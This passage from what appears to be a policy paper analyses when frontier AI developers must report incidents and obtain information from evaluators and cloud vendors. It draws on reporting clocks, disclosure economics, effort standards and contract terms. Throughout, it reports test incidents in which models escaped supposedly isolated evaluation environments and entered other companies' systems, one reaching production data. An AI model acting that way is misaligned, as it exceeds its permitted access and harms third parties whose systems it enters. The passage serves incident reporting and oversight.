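Other US law does little to fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) conclude in the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour in a test unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific rule. They mention a federal bill that would require reports of dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. The bill would not necessarily cover a model that wrongly treated its task as an exercise.

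The data breaches occurred at the companies whose systems the models entered. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. All 50 states have breach-notification laws for certain kinds of personal information, and if the rows contained such information, the affected company might have had to notify people. It could not have done so before Anthropic contacted it, because it had not noticed the intrusion. A late discovery by a developer or its vendor can therefore delay a third company's reports as well.

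The European position is less clear. If Anthropic's incidents counted as serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code, and Anthropic became aware of them on 24 July, its initial report was due on 29 July, the day before its public announcement. The Commission had published a reporting template the previous November, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a law firm's analysis, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. Anthropic does not mention a filing with the AI Office in its account. Meta did not sign the Code, so it has no fixed number of days to report, but the AI Act still requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

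### Three rules for deciding when a developer knows

The simplest rule starts the clock at actual knowledge, when someone at the developer learns of the incident. It is easy to apply because a phone call or an email has a date, and no developer has to report an incident it hasn't heard of. But a slow vendor postpones the deadline without penalty to the developer, which may come to prefer vendors that withhold bad news.

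Imputed knowledge is knowledge that the law treats a firm as having because its agent has it. Courts attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, since a company can only know things through people. Agency law extends this to outsiders who act on the company's behalf and under its control. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, imputes an agent's knowledge to the company when that knowledge is material to the agent's duties. It makes exceptions when the agent acts against the company's interests for its own purposes, or owes someone else a duty to keep the fact secret.

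These conditions fit evaluators poorly. An evaluator that runs tests to the developer's detailed instructions may be an agent, but one hired to form its own judgement probably is not. Regulators want evaluators to be independent, but independence weakens the argument for imputing their knowledge to the developer. Exceptions to the rule may also prevent imputation. If Irregular had owed Anthropic a duty not to pass on what it learned on 27 July, a court might have declined to impute that knowledge to Google. A court might also decline to impute knowledge of a mistake that a vendor hid purely to protect itself, although regulators would particularly want to know about it.

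A "should have known" rule starts the clock on the day a reasonably careful developer would have found out. It is the only one of the three rules that can start the clock before anyone has read the logs. No document records that date, so a court or regulator has to work it out in hindsight. Anthropic could argue that no reasonable company would have searched in April for a problem present in one run out of 23,500. A regulator could answer that Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look, so the search was clearly feasible.

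A hypothetical timeline shows how much the rules differ. Suppose that in March 2027 an outside evaluator tests a frontier model, and an incident occurs that meets the definition in both state laws. Each event in the timeline happens at 9 a.m.

- **1 March:** The incident occurs. Transcripts go automatically to the developer, and nobody reads them.
- **8 March:** A reasonably careful developer would have reviewed the transcripts by now.
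- **15 March:** An engineer at the evaluator reads the logs and recognises the incident.
- **29 March:** The evaluator tells the developer, which accepts at once that the incident is reportable.

| Rule | Clock starts | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual knowledge** | 29 March | 1 April | 13 April |
| **Imputed knowledge** | 15 March | 18 March | 30 March |
| **Should have known** | 8 March | 11 March | 23 March |

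If the clock starts only when the developer has actual knowledge, a developer with a 15-day deadline can report to the state 43 days after the incident and still be on time. If the law imputes the evaluator's knowledge to the developer, a 72-hour deadline passes 11 days before the evaluator tells the developer, and a 15-day deadline leaves the developer one day to report. If the clock starts when the developer should have known, the developer misses both deadlines before the evaluator's message arrives.

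The RAISE Act still allows a large developer to assert that another person was responsible for the harm from an incident, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. That argument concerns blame for the harm and would not obviously excuse a late report.

### How privacy and securities law choose

The GDPR, Europe's general data-protection law, starts the reporting clock at actual knowledge and places a separate duty on the vendor. A "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor", such as a payroll firm or a cloud host, handles the data for it. Under Article 33, the controller must notify the authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The processor must notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a breach.

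In draft guidance from 2017, European data-protection authorities treated a controller as aware of a breach as soon as its processor was, but the final version starts the controller's clock when the processor informs it. The processor does not have to assess the risk to people first, so it has no reason to wait until it knows how bad the breach was. In the invented timeline, an equivalent rule with a 72-hour limit would give the developer until 1 April, and the evaluator would have to explain why it did not inform the developer between 15 and 29 March. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act imposes such a duty to inform on evaluators, so for now a developer can get the same effect only through its contracts.

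The US health-privacy rules, known as HIPAA, combine all three approaches. A hospital or insurer must notify patients of a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. Discovery occurs on the first day the hospital or insurer knows of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The rules also treat the hospital or insurer as knowing what its staff and agents know. Its vendors, called business associates, must themselves notify it of breaches, also within 60 days.

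The time limit can therefore be twice as long when a business associate is not an agent. If a billing company is an independent contractor, it may take up to 60 days to tell the hospital, which then has up to 60 more to tell patients, for a total of 120. If the billing company is the hospital's agent, both periods start on the same day, so the hospital must tell patients within 60 days. Agency depends mainly on whether the hospital has the right to control how the billing company does its work. A hospital that supervises its vendor closely gets a shorter deadline than one that leaves the vendor alone, although it is also better placed to learn of problems early.

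The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule on cyber incidents starts its clock later. As Merken and Scarcella explain, a listed company must disclose an incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The company may not unreasonably delay that determination after discovering the incident. The rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so a breach at its cloud provider can require a filing. The SEC refused some companies' requests to exempt third-party systems, but it accepted that companies generally need not make inquiries beyond their regular channels of communication with third-party providers.

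A listed company must therefore act on what its cloud provider tells it but generally does not have to press for more. This rule would be weak for AI incidents, because a developer could choose reporting channels that carry little information. It also did not obviously apply to the test incidents at Google and Meta, both listed companies, because the models entered other companies' systems, not those that Google or Meta used.

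### Early mistakes and late facts

Early reports will often contain errors. The developers' first public accounts of the Irregular incidents differed on who was at fault. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with its partner, whereas Meta, which was still investigating, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic also had to correct the name of an evaluation four days after publishing its post. A report due within 72 hours of a vendor's first alarm would contain more errors of this kind, and might name a company that was not involved. An office that received many such reports would have to spend time discarding false alarms.

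Late reporting does damage that later corrections cannot repair. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission reasons that the signs leading up to an incident are often scattered and short-lived, and may be lost or overwritten by the time the developer becomes aware of it. Companies whose systems a model has entered also will not know to change their passwords or check their data until someone tells them.

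When developers share a vendor, one developer's delay exposes the others too. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April and Google's from May, and Irregular attributes them to the same problem. If someone had read the April transcripts in April and told Irregular, Google's tests in May would probably have run in a closed environment. An early report would have been useful even if it had contained only the vendor's name and the fact that a supposedly isolated test had reached the internet.

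Most of these laws allow early, incomplete reports. California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer amend its first report, and the GDPR lets a controller supply information in phases. The European Code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. A developer with the same doubt has a reason to wait until it is certain that an incident occurred, and under SB 53 it can argue that it has not "discovered" the incident until then.

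A 72-hour deadline seems reasonable if it runs from the developer's own knowledge and the first report can be short. If the law treats the vendor's knowledge as the developer's, 15 days is safer because it gives the vendor's message time to arrive, though barely enough in the invented case. Neither rule would have led anyone to discover what was in the April transcripts sooner, because nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had recognised what they contained. The law would have to require someone to read the transcripts for that to happen.

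## How hard a developer must look

If the law requires developers to report only what they know, they may be less likely to read records such as Anthropic's April transcripts, because they may have to report what they find. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly with models of companies that can choose whether to test their products before selling them.

### Why a firm may prefer not to know

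*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) models a seller that can test its product for free, and finds that the seller will choose not to test only if the law requires it to disclose the results. If sellers may keep results secret, buyers assume that a silent seller ran the test and disliked the result, so the seller does better to test and publish. If sellers must disclose every result they have, a law-abiding seller is silent only if it never ran the test. Buyers then have less reason to be suspicious of its silence, so it can choose not to test.

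*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that investigation costs some firms more than others. It shows that information is worth less to a firm when it must disclose what it learns, so fewer firms investigate. A slight extension of one of the paper's numerical examples gives an idea of how much less the information is worth. A product costs nothing to make, and 90% of consumers value it at 5 while the rest value it at 7. The product causes harm of 4 with probability 0.8 or harm of 6 with probability 0.2, and consumers bear the harm.

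Under mandatory disclosure, consumers expect harm of 4.4 from a firm that has not investigated. That firm charges 0.6, sells to everyone and earns 0.6 per consumer. A firm that investigates earns 1 per consumer if the harm is 4, but 0.1 if it is 6, because only the consumers who value the product at 7 will then buy it. Its expected profit is 0.82 per consumer, which is 0.22 more than without investigating, so the information is worth 0.22 per consumer to the firm.

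Now suppose firms can keep bad results secret and half of them investigate. Consumers can't tell whether a silent firm is ignorant or hiding a harm of 6, so they expect a harm of about 4.67 from it, and it earns 0.33. A firm that investigates earns 1 after good news and 0.33 after bad news, so the information is worth 0.53, more than twice as much as before. Only about 0.05 of the increase comes from being able to hide bad news. The other 0.27 or so comes from consumers' suspicion of silent firms, which mandatory disclosure removes.

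A regulator can also remove that suspicion by accepting "unknown" as an innocent answer. The European documentation form comes close to this by allowing "N/A" for energy. If the form also asked whether the developer had requested the figure, officials could again treat some missing figures as more suspicious than others.

Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure can raise or lower social welfare, depending on the costs and on how useful the information is. They say that if the government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, it should also require disclosure, because firms could no longer respond by learning less. In practice, regulators know too little to do this, and their rules cover narrow tests. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

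Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favourable to mandatory disclosure, at least for sellers. Some information has no social value because it only helps one party get a better deal, and sellers who are allowed to hide bad news spend too much on gathering information. It can therefore be an improvement if mandatory disclosure makes them investigate less.

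But this result assumes that buyer and seller start out equally well informed, as Bar-Gill and Porat point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017). In their example, someone who has lived in a house for ten years suspects that there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor. If the main use of the survey is to let somebody fix the problem, then under mandatory disclosure the owners with the strongest suspicions do not hire a surveyor, because buyers cannot tell them apart from owners with less to worry about. A developer that has heard rumours about an evaluator's logs is in much the same position. Mandatory disclosure is still the better rule in their basic model, because a seller who is allowed to keep quiet never passes on bad news. This suggests keeping the duty to report and adding a duty to obtain. Matthews and Postlewaite likewise end by discussing laws that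 would make testing compulsory.

### When a developer will ask its vendor

All of these models concern sellers and buyers, and a regulator does not buy anything from a developer. A simpler condition, which comes from none of these papers, fits the developer and its vendor more directly. A developer with only a duty to report will ask a vendor for a fact if

B > c + qD,

where B is the developer's own benefit from knowing the fact, c is the cost of asking, q is the chance that the answer is adverse, and D is what disclosing an adverse answer would cost. D could include an investigation, a delayed launch and lost customers.

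Suppose that knowing what happened in an evaluator's test environment is worth $50,000 to a developer and that asking costs $20,000. There is a 20% chance that the answer is adverse, and disclosing an adverse answer, as the duty to report requires, would cost $500,000. The expected cost of asking is then $20,000 + 0.2 × $500,000 = $120,000, so the developer does not ask. Without the duty it would have asked, because $50,000 is more than $20,000. In this case the duty deprives the developer of the information without giving the regulator any. Making the request free would not help, since the expected cost of disclosure alone is $100,000. With the other figures unchanged, the developer would ask only if the chance of an adverse answer were below 6% or if disclosure cost less than $150,000.

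This is strategic ignorance. It depends on the developer having a rough idea of q and D, expecting to obey the law once it has the answer, and expecting no penalty for failing to ask. The fact must also be likely to stay hidden if nobody asks. If there is an 80% chance that the same fact would come out anyway, at the same cost, asking adds only a fifth of the $100,000. The right-hand side then falls to $40,000, and the developer asks.

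B can also be much larger than $50,000. An AI developer whose models are breaking into other companies' systems wants to know about it, both to protect its customers and because it could be sued. Anthropic searched its old evaluation transcripts although apparently no US law on frontier AI required it to. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack presumably raised Anthropic's estimate of q, which by the formula should have made Anthropic less willing to look, but the disclosure evidently also raised the value of knowing by enough to outweigh this.

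For other facts, B may be close to zero. A developer that pays its cloud company by the chip-hour has little use for the site's electricity reading. If the reading is worth $500 to the developer but costs $2,000 in staff time to get, the developer will not ask for it, even if no answer could be embarrassing. This probably explains many gaps in developers' knowledge. A duty to obtain also helps here, and more easily, because the developer has little reason to resist it.

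*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) gives a reason to be careful about punishing concealment more heavily instead. In its model, a seller who hides an estimate of an asset's value may have to pay damages to the buyer, and higher damages make the seller disclose less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. Fines paid to a government would not have that effect, but they would make it more expensive to know something and not report it without making it more expensive not to know, unless the law also penalised a failure to ask.

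### Wilful blindness and its limits

Under an older doctrine, American courts may treat wilful blindness as knowledge where a law applies only to those who know a fact. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The case concerned a company that had copied a competitor's deep fryer. According to the law firm Finnegan, the company worked from a fryer bought overseas that had no patent markings, and it did not tell the lawyer checking for patents that its product was a copy. The lawyer missed the patent and cleared the fryer for sale. The court could see no motive for not telling the lawyer about the copying except to be able to deny knowledge later.

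A developer that never asks its evaluator about incidents has done much less than willful blindness requires. As the law firm White & Case explains, the Supreme Court rejected a lower court's test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" because it did not require active efforts to avoid knowing. In the worked example, the developer thinks an adverse answer has a 20% chance, which is hardly a high probability, and it only refrains from sending an email. The doctrine would be more likely to apply to a developer that heard an informal warning from an evaluator and then told the evaluator to delete the logs or put nothing in writing.

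Wilful blindness is also hard to apply to figures. Although a court can treat a company as knowing that a fryer had a patent, it cannot easily treat a developer as knowing that a data centre used 27.3 gigawatt-hours, because the developer has no belief about that number to avoid confirming. The doctrine is also useful only where a statute makes knowledge relevant, as ARI's proposed penalties for knowingly false statements would. It can therefore cover a few flagrant cases, but legislators who want developers to make ordinary inquiries have to write that duty into the law.

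### What "best" and "reasonable" efforts have meant

Legislators usually write such a duty with an effort standard, a phrase that sets how hard someone must try. Most of the case law on these phrases comes from business contracts, including the leading American case, a dispute over beer sales.

In 1972 the brewing company Falstaff bought the Ballantine brands for $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents a barrel for six years, and promised to use its "best efforts" to maintain a high volume of sales. A new owner took control in 1975, when Falstaff could barely meet its payroll. He cut Ballantine's advertising budget from $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed the depot that served small shops and bars around New York. By 1976 Ballantine's sales were 46% below their 1974 level, while other smaller brewers' sales had fallen 13%. Falstaff made $8.7 million that year.

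In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation*, Judge Friendly (1979) held that Falstaff had broken its promise. Once Falstaff was out of danger, it at least had to explore whether it could slow Ballantine's decline through steps that would not involve substantial losses, though it did not have to bankrupt itself promoting Ballantine. The seller's representative did not have to identify those steps, only to show that Falstaff did not care about Ballantine's sales volume. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster.

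This division of the burden of proof would suit a regulator, which seldom knows what a vendor could have told a developer. The regulator would have to show only that the developer was indifferent to getting the information. The developer would then have to show that no affordable step would have produced it.

A duty to use best efforts requires diligence as well as honesty. *Farnsworth on Contracts*, a standard treatise quoted in Mondaq's *Best Efforts and Endeavours*, says that "best efforts" "has diligence as its essence" and is more exacting than the good faith the law expects of every party to a contract. A developer could honestly report that it does not know a figure without having looked for it diligently.

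"Commercially reasonable efforts" can be a weaker standard than "best efforts". A Delaware court considered the phrase after the drug company Cephalon bought a business and then stopped developing a product that the sellers had hoped would earn them further payments. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies Commercially Reasonable Efforts in Earn Out Provisions* reports that the court read the clause as forbidding only actions against the buyer's self-interest. The court thought a duty to take all reasonable steps to solve problems would be closer to best efforts. A reporting law that used the phrase in this sense would achieve almost nothing, because a developer rarely harms its own interests by not asking its vendors for information a regulator wants.

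Another Delaware case concerned the same phrase. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris, a medical robotics company, for $3.4 billion in cash and promised to pay more if Auris's products reached certain milestones. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court largely affirmed a ruling that Johnson & Johnson had failed to use commercially reasonable efforts to reach them, according to *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. This contract measured the buyer's efforts against its own usual conduct, a standard that Mondaq's *Delaware Courts Sharpen Focus on Earn Outs* calls "inward-facing". The buyer could not cite its business judgment as a reason not to pursue the milestones, and missing the first one did not necessarily excuse it from trying to reach the later ones.

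A standard based on how hard a developer looks for information for its own purposes might work quite well for AI developers. A developer that queries its cloud bills line by line to save money would have to be similarly persistent when it needs a figure for a report. If a data center operator refused to give hourly meter readings, the developer might still have to ask for the monthly total.

It is doubtful that American courts rank these phrases as lawyers often do, with best efforts the most demanding, then reasonable efforts, then commercially reasonable efforts. In a 2017 dispute over a merger of two pipeline companies, Delaware's Supreme Court read both "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" as requiring the parties to take all reasonable steps. The Cephalon ruling supports the opposite view, though it too depended on the wording of one contract. A legislature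 that writes only "reasonable efforts" will therefore leave developers unsure how hard they must look. The European Commission's "best efforts" exception for older models has the same weakness, and American cases would not bind anyone interpreting it.

### Standards from chemical reporting and litigation

US chemical law determines how hard a company must look by defining the information it must report. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, companies that make or import certain chemicals must report what is "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" them. The Environmental Protection Agency defines this as all information in the company's possession or control, plus all information that a reasonable person in a similar position might be expected to possess, control or know. A company may have to question staff well below management, and sometimes people outside the company, to fill gaps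 in what it knows.

Comparing a company with others in a similar position prevents it from benefiting from unusual carelessness, but the comparison is less useful when the whole industry is careless. Few developers publish how much energy they use for training, so a developer could argue that its peers do not know their own figures either, though some may well know them.

Another standard comes from civil litigation, where the US federal rules of civil procedure require a party to produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Courts disagree about what control means. Some apply a legal-right test, under which a party controls a document if it has the legal right to obtain it on demand. Others apply a practical-ability test, under which a party controls a document if it can obtain it in practice, even without a legal right to it.

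Federal courts in California, where several frontier developers are based, follow the legal-right test. In a 1999 citric acid price-fixing case, the federal appeals court for the state declined to order an American accounting firm to produce records held by a Swiss firm in the same international network, because the Swiss firm was legally free to refuse. Federal courts in New York generally apply the practical-ability test. Either test could serve as a model for a duty to obtain vendors' information, though neither governs SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

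### One request to a cloud operator

The standards can lead to quite different conduct. In the invented training run described earlier, the site used between 23.8 and 30.2 gigawatt-hours. The operator's meter covers the whole hall, including other customers, and the contract does not mention meter readings. If the developer asked, the operator would refuse to release the raw readings because they could reveal how much the other customers use, but it would calculate the developer's share for $15,000.

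| Standard | Must the developer ask? | What must it do after the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to report only** | No | Nothing; it may give its own estimate |
| **Commercially reasonable efforts, as in the Cephalon case** | Probably not | Nothing |
| **Commercially reasonable efforts, as in the Auris case** | Yes, if it pursues similar data for its own business | Pay, if it would pay for data it wanted itself |
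| **Reasonable efforts** | Yes | Ask what else is available and probably pay |
| **Best efforts, as in *Bloor*** | Yes | Pay, offer to keep other customers' data confidential, and be ready to prove that no other affordable step existed |
| **Known to or reasonably ascertainable by** | Yes, if similar developers could be expected to have the figure | Buy the calculated share if similar developers would |
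| **Control, legal-right test** | No, because the contract gives it no right | Nothing |
| **Control, practical-ability test** | Yes, if the operator usually helps customers who ask | Probably pay, since the calculated share is within reach |

These answers are predictions, and a court could disagree with several of them, especially about the fee. At an assumed eight cents a kilowatt-hour, the site's electricity for the training run costs about $2 million, so the $15,000 fee is less than 1% of that. If the operator wanted $1 million for the calculation, only a very demanding reading of best efforts would require the developer to pay. None of the standards would require the developer to move the run to another cloud company.

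If the contract did give the developer a right to its share of the readings, the legal-right test would change from one of the most lenient standards in the table to one of the strictest, because the developer would have to use that right even if other developers did not. But a developer that prefers not to know can leave the clause out, so a reporting law that relied on the legal-right test would reward developers for signing weak contracts. The practical-ability test is harder to evade this way, because a large customer's influence over its supplier does not depend on one clause.

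### How strict the standard should be

The main argument for a strict standard is that a lenient one lets developers move work to vendors to escape reporting. Suppose a developer needs research that could produce a reportable incident, and doing it in-house costs $1 million. The developer would then learn of any incident. By the earlier figures, that knowledge is worth $50,000 to it but brings an expected disclosure cost of $100,000, so the net cost of working in-house is $1.05 million. A contractor charges $1.03 million and mentions incidents only if asked. If the developer's only duty is to report what it knows, it saves $20,000 by hiring the contractor and not asking.

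With a duty to obtain, the developer must also pay $20,000 to ask, and it again bears the $100,000 cost and gains the $50,000 benefit. The contractor costs $1.1 million in total. Because the developer no longer gains an advantage from not knowing, it keeps the work in-house. A strict standard also treats companies more equally. Without one, a developer that runs its own data centres would have to report facts that a competitor renting the same machines could omit.

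This argument rests more on incentives than on documented cases, and it is easy to overstate. Developers hire vendors mostly for their skills, equipment or speed, and $20,000 will not often decide where a million-dollar project goes. Outsourcing also gives the evidence to people the developer does not control, who may disclose it. But even if automated research moves to contractors for reasons unrelated to the reporting rules, a duty limited to what the developer itself knows will cover less of that research each year.

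A strict standard could also lead developers to bring evaluations in-house, where they could control the records, or to hire only evaluators that accept close supervision. Governments want more independent evaluation, so a duty that made outside evaluators a legal burden would partly defeat its own purpose.

Cost is the most common argument for leniency, but its strength depends heavily on who is paying. A developer that asked 150 vendors for ten facts each, at $400 of staff time per fact, would spend $600,000. For a developer above the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in AI development spending, that is at most 0.06%. A small company that must document its training data under California's AB 2013 might have only one data broker to ask, but it has no compliance department and little influence over the broker. Answering requests also costs vendors money, and a cloud company with 50 developers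 as customers could receive 50 differently worded requests for the same measurement.

A vague standard also costs money. Falstaff learned what its "best efforts" required seven years after it signed the contract, and a year after the royalty period ended. A developer filing every quarter would want to know what the standard requires before its first filing, and its lawyers would probably tell it to assume the strictest reading.

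Developers that fear being judged in hindsight over-report to protect themselves. If omitting a reportable fact could bring a $1 million fine and adding an item to a filing costs $5,000, a developer that is sure any omission would be caught will include anything with more than a 0.5% chance of being reportable. Among items near that threshold, officials would find about one in 200 that mattered. The duty to obtain makes this worse because it gives the developer more doubtful facts to include. Vendors that receive a vague request may also send far more than anyone will read.

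But much of the over-reporting in this example comes from uncertainty about what to report, which a legislature can reduce without lowering the effort standard. It could list a few facts, such as a site's energy use or the incidents in an evaluator's test environment, and require developers to obtain them wherever they have the practical ability to do so. For everything else, it could require no more than the chemical standard, which covers what similar companies would be expected to know. Regulators could say in advance which steps they will accept as sufficient, and set penalties high enough to make asking vendors worthwhile. A developer could then no longer excuse missing information by pointing to a contract it had helped to write, and a cloud operator would know in advance which reading all its customers would request.

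## Getting the information by contract or from vendors directly

A duty to obtain information binds the developer but not the vendor. An evaluator or cloud company that hasn't agreed to share information can refuse the developer's request. Developers can prepare for this by writing a duty to share information into the vendor's contract. A legislature can also require vendors to report directly to the regulator.

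### A request that passes through two contracts

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to run cyberattack tests, and the evaluator rents the test environment from a small hosting company. On 1 March a test that should have stayed offline reaches the internet, and the only trace is in the hosting company's network log. On 15 April, while preparing a quarterly report, the developer asks the evaluator whether any test connected to an outside system. The evaluator forwards the question to the hosting company, which deletes its network logs after 30 days and truthfully answers that it has no record of such a connection. The developer reports no incident.

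The firms in this story had agreed too little in advance, though nobody lied or refused to help. The contract should have named the records to keep, including the network traffic. A promise to keep "relevant records" lets the hosting company decide what is relevant, and it may never have heard of a critical safety incident. The retention period also has to be longer than problems usually take to surface. At least 85 days passed before anyone at Anthropic knew of its earliest incidents, so 60 days would have been too short. If full traffic is too bulky to store for that long, the hosting company could keep it for a month and a list of addresses, times and volumes for a year.

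A request only works if the developer knows what to ask. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) distinguishes between "pull", where the customer requests information, and "push", where the supplier volunteers it, and recommends that contracts provide for both. A clause requiring incident notices is an example of push. If the hosting company has three days to tell the evaluator and the evaluator then has three days to tell the developer, the news can take six days to arrive, but requiring the hosting company to notify both at once cuts this to three. A vendor with several clients should also have to warn all of them about a fault it finds while working for one, as Irregular did in July, which it can do without naming that client.

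An audit right lets the developer check a vendor's answers instead of having to trust them. The contract should specify who may inspect, how often and who pays.

None of these terms binds the hosting company, which signed a contract only with the evaluator. A flow-down clause addresses this by requiring the evaluator to put the same terms, including the flow-down clause itself, into its contract with the hosting company, which must then do the same with its own subcontractors. The risk that some contract omits the terms grows with the length of the chain. If each of three successive contracts has a 90% chance of containing them, the chance that all three do is about 73%. Developers can improve these odds by asking for a list of subcontractors and a copy of the relevant clauses.

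Finally, the contract should permit the developer, the vendor and any subcontractor to give the listed facts to a regulator without each other's consent. Otherwise the developer may receive the log under a promise of confidentiality and be unsure whether it can report the log's contents.

The log would still have been available for the request of 15 April if the retention period had been one year. A notice clause might have brought the news in the first week of March, but only if somebody at the hosting company was watching the traffic.

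### What European law puts in the contract

The EU's AI Act will require contracts of roughly this kind for high-risk AI systems, which include some that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and a firm that supplies something for it must specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* covers suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes. It exempts suppliers that make their work public under a free and open-source licence, unless that work is a general-purpose AI model. *Recital 88*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions model training, testing and evaluation among the things suppliers provide.

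A frontier developer will usually be the supplier under this rule. For example, if another company builds the developer's model into a recruitment tool, the developer must agree to help that company. The rule covers the developer's own vendors only if the developer itself sells a high-risk system. There is no experience with the rule yet, because an amendment in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

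Article 25(4) is also vague about subcontractors. Its wording suggests that the provider makes a separate agreement with every supplier, but a provider cannot sign a contract with a supplier it does not know about. Schnurr therefore favours having each supplier collect the necessary information from its own suppliers. He would limit the statutory duty to firms that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. In the example, the law would then require nothing of the hosting company, and the provider would depend entirely on the flow-down clause to get that company's information. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared, and a narrow duty suits large suppliers. But the practical problem he describes is real, especially when an AI agent calls an outside web service whose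 owner does not know what the agent is for.

According to Schnurr, suppliers may also decline a request for information that the provider doesn't need for a particular obligation under the Act. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more the provider may ask about it. Developers could usefully limit their requests in the same way even where no law requires it. For example, a vendor can answer "Please send the site's overhead factor for 1 January to 31 March, for the energy entry in our model documentation" more easily than a request for all environmental data.

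The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, is a more detailed model from another industry. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. It does not regulate AI developers as such. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex sets minimum terms for every contract under which a financial firm buys computing or other information technology services. These terms require the supplier to cooperate fully with the firm's regulators and, if an incident affects the service, to help at no extra cost or at a price fixed in advance. The contract must also state where the supplier will process data and whether it may subcontract important services.

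Stricter terms apply when the service supports a critical or important function. The supplier must report developments that could seriously affect its service, and the financial firm and the regulator must have unrestricted rights to inspect and to copy important documents. A frontier AI law could make the same distinction by treating a vendor as critical if a reporting duty depends on its records. Critical vendors would include evaluators, operators of training sites and contractors that run research agents, while an office email supplier could keep its ordinary contract.

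DORA also requires each financial firm to keep a register of all its technology contracts and show it to the regulator on request. For critical or important functions, the register must include more about the supply chain and subcontractors, as explained in the *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024) from the ESAs, the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. Regulators of frontier AI have no comparable register, so an official who wanted the hosting company's log would first have to identify the company.

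### Why a vendor may still not answer

A data broker's list of sources may be its most valuable asset, because a developer with the list could buy from the publishers directly. Oddly, Article 25 of the AI Act expressly protects trade secrets in connection with its second and third paragraphs but not its fourth, which requires written agreements. According to Schnurr, Recital 88 fills this gap by stating that suppliers need not compromise their trade secrets.

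The broker could instead file the list confidentially with the regulator and give the developer a dated receipt. Schnurr suggests this for highly sensitive information, but he notes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for it, because the supplier owes its duty to the provider. A reporting law would have to state that the broker's filing counts. An independent auditor could also read the list and confirm to the developer, for example, that the broker had written permission for 94% of the articles. This needs only a contract, but an auditor chosen and paid by the broker would have some reason to be lenient.

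Shared hardware raises a different problem, because the record may reveal other customers' business. Suppose the data hall from the earlier energy example has two tenants and uses 50.4 gigawatt-hours during the training run, including 42 for the chips. If the developer saw both totals, it could subtract the 21.6 its own chips used from the 42 and learn that the other tenant's chips used 20.4. But it needs only the ratio, 50.4 ÷ 42 = 1.2, which an auditor could certify after reading the meters. Multiplying 21.6 by 1.2 gives 25.9 gigawatt-hours for the report, and the ratio alone doesn't reveal how much the other tenant used. DORA allows for this kind of solution by letting the parties agree on "alternative assurance levels" where an inspection would affect other clients' rights.

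Aggregation also works for most facts about labellers. A regulator that wants to know how a labelling firm treats its workers seldom needs their names. The firm can report median hourly pay and the number of complaints for each country, combining countries with very few workers because a median for two people nearly reveals their wages. If a complaint needs investigation, the firm could replace the worker's name with a code and let an auditor match the code to the payslip on the firm's premises. Aggregation is less suitable for incidents, because the one unusual case is what matters.

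Existing contracts may have years to run, and vendors have no obligation to renegotiate them. A developer can ask its most important vendors for an amendment now and wait until renewal for the rest. A statute can set a deadline for every contract to comply. DORA became law in December 2022 and applied from 17 January 2025, so financial firms had about 25 months to renegotiate. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a set of templates from a lawyers' society, includes sections on record keeping and technical documentation, which should save some drafting. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms for Article 25(4).

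Model contract terms are of little use when a cloud company will not negotiate. Schnurr expects the market to help somewhat, because customers with compliance duties will prefer suppliers that help them comply. But he concedes that unequal power can prevent agreement and that cooperation may break down after a serious incident. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026), a policy study of organisations in four African countries, also notes that intellectual property, security concerns or weak contractual rights may prevent customers from getting complete information.

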